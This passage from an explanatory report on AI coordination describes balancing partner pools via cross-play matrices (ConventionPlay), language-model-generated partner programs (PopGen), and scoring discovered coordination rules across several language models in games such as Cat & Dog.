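Suppose eight out of ten training partners read a lit bulb as a cat. An Alice who signals accordingly averages 6, which beats the 5 she would get by removing the wall. If the search then adds a program that uses her code, nine out of eleven partners agree with her, so the larger pool is less balanced and her average rises to about 6.4. A cooperative search would need to add partners that do badly with the current champion but well with copies of themselves.

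### Finding the conventions in a pool

To balance a pool, a designer first has to know which conventions it contains. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) defines conventions by how well policies work together. A *system of conventions* is a collection of sets, *C*₁ to *C*<sub>q</sub>, that together cover all policies. Each set contains the policies that implement one convention, and any two policies in the same set should do well together. The sets may overlap, because an adaptable policy can follow several conventions.

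To test this in practice, the designer pairs every policy in the pool with every other, records the scores in a cross-play matrix, and groups policies that have similar rows. Cat & Dog would give a matrix like the one below. The safe program removes the wall as Alice and bails as Bob when it sees only a light.

| | Cat code, program 1 | Cat code, program 2 | Dog code | Safe program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
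| Cat code, program 1 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 2.75 |
| Cat code, program 2 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 2.75 |
| Dog code | −10 | −10 | 10 | 2.75 |
| Safe program | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5 |

The two programs with the cat code have identical rows, so they form one group. The 2.75 is the average of 5, when the safe program plays Alice, and 0.5, when it plays Bob and bails. Programs can be grouped this way without reading them or listing the game's symmetries, a step that other-play requires.

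Once the groups are known, training can choose a convention with equal probability, then choose a policy from that group. If 95% of the signalling programs use the cat code, this *rebalancing* reduces that code's effective share to one half. The value of allowing light codes then falls from 8.1 to 0, and removing the wall becomes the better choice. In a matching game whose training pool was heavily skewed, Sriraman and colleagues found that rebalancing improved results with evenly distributed partners by up to 40%.

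Rebalancing can't add a convention that the pool lacks. For example, a pool of programs written only by Gemini might contain no dog code. The designer also has to choose the number of groups. The experiments involved only a handful of conventions.

### Partners that can adapt

Most training pools contain partners that each follow one fixed convention. An agent trained with them learns to follow its partner's convention, even when the partner could have switched to a better one. ConventionPlay therefore adds partners that can adapt to some of the conventions but not all. To do well with this mixture, an agent has to find out which conventions its partner can adapt to.

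The researchers trained neural networks for three kinds of game: choosing matching actions over twenty rounds, meeting at one of several landmarks, and dividing up the steps of building an object. The table gives scores out of 100 for the versions in which every convention had a different value. It compares ConventionPlay, using the grouping method described above, with the best of the other methods in each case.

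| Game | Fixed partners, ConventionPlay | Fixed partners, best other | Adaptive partners, ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Building an object | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

Sriraman and colleagues summarise ConventionPlay's results when conventions differ in value as a gain of 10–50% with adaptive partners and a loss of 0–5% with fixed ones. The loss was larger in one version of the building game, where ConventionPlay scored 74 with fixed partners and the best other method scored 81.

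The loss comes from testing the partner. When a fixed partner used only the least valuable convention in the matching game, ConventionPlay tried alternatives for three to six rounds before adopting it. Most of the other agents adopted it after one to three. Testing helps only if the players have time to use what they learn. Cat & Dog ends after one guess, but in Ad-Hoc Conventions, what players learn from an early mistake can lead to nine good rounds.

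All of this evidence comes from trained networks. A text rule could contain similar advice, such as "suggest the better option for a few rounds, then follow your partner." None of the four searches for coordination rules deliberately used partners with different capacities to adapt, so there is no direct evidence that a search would find such a rule.

### Asking a language model for varied partners

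Language models can also write the partner pool. In *PopGen* (2026), Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues had Gemini describe many styles of play, such as a cook who only carries onions to the pot. Gemini then selected the best descriptions, turned them into programs, and judged from recordings whether each program behaved as described. When a program didn't, Gemini revised it using advice from a second model, Gemini 3 Pro.

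The researchers trained a neural network with these partners and tested it with partners that people had scripted. It had the highest average score in all four games. They also recorded its score with its least compatible partner, which better reveals catastrophic mismatches. In the cooking game Overcooked, that score was 31.2, compared with 11.2 for the best other method, but it varied greatly from run to run. In a game where two players had to choose the same one of four equally good landmarks, the network scored 1.41 and the best other method scored 1.40.

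The landmark game is the most similar to Cat & Dog because its conventions are arbitrary. The other method, CoMeDi, which deliberately trains partners to be incompatible with those already in the pool, did just as well in this game. Partners with different personalities are useful in a kitchen, but a cautious Alice and a bold Alice may still use the same light code. When conventions are arbitrary, the partners in the pool should use different codes, but if a single language model writes them all, most may use the same code.

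Learning from a pool has helped trained agents before. Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) trained a network on Hanabi games played by up to 12 policies to predict a player's hidden cards, as described in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*. The network predicted the cards of a policy it had never seen nearly as well as a network trained on that policy. However, the new policies came from the same training methods as the old ones, so this was an easier test than playing with an agent from another developer.

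PopGen's partners are ordinary programs, so a search for coordination rules could use them with little extra computation. So far, Teiletche and colleagues have used them only to train neural networks.

### Scoring rules with several models

The most direct remedy is to use cross-model cross-play scores as the fitness measure. In Hayler and colleagues' existing data on Cat & Dog, Gemini's programs score 10.00 with one another when they have no CFD and 5.00 with the hand-written one, so a search that used only Gemini would discard the hand-written CFD. A cross-model search would keep it, because it greatly improves play between different models in this game.

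A search that scores rules across several models need not be much larger. The Oxford search stored 15 programs per game, all written by Grok, and could instead have stored three from each of five models. The extra cost would come mainly from some models' higher prices. None of the four projects tried this, so cross-model fitness remains untested as a way to find coordination rules.

A rule can still fail badly with one model despite a high average score. Suppose four out of five models use the cat code, and a rule tells Alice to signal with it. She earns 10 with each of those four and loses 10 with the fifth, for an average of 6, so the rule beats removing the wall. If fitness is instead the score with the worst partner, signalling scores −10 and removing the wall scores 5.

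But scoring a convention by its worst partner can lower performance with the other partners. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, one unreliable model could make the search reject a convention that all the others share, and everyone would score 8 instead of 10. The designer has to decide how much ordinary performance to give up for protection against a rare mismatch, because the search can't.

Whichever fitness function the search uses, the designer still needs to test the result with models that played no part in the search. Hayler and colleagues did this with the discovered CFD and found modest gains with other models. Such a test measures overfitting but doesn't prevent it. If the designer runs several searches and picks the result that does best with a reserved model, that model has become a training partner too, and the final test needs another model.

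New models also keep replacing old ones. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote every program in the Oxford search, but it was deprecated before Hayler and colleagues ran their experiment with worked examples, so they had to use Grok 4.5. A developer who relies on a discovered rule would have to repeat the cross-model test whenever a major new model appears.
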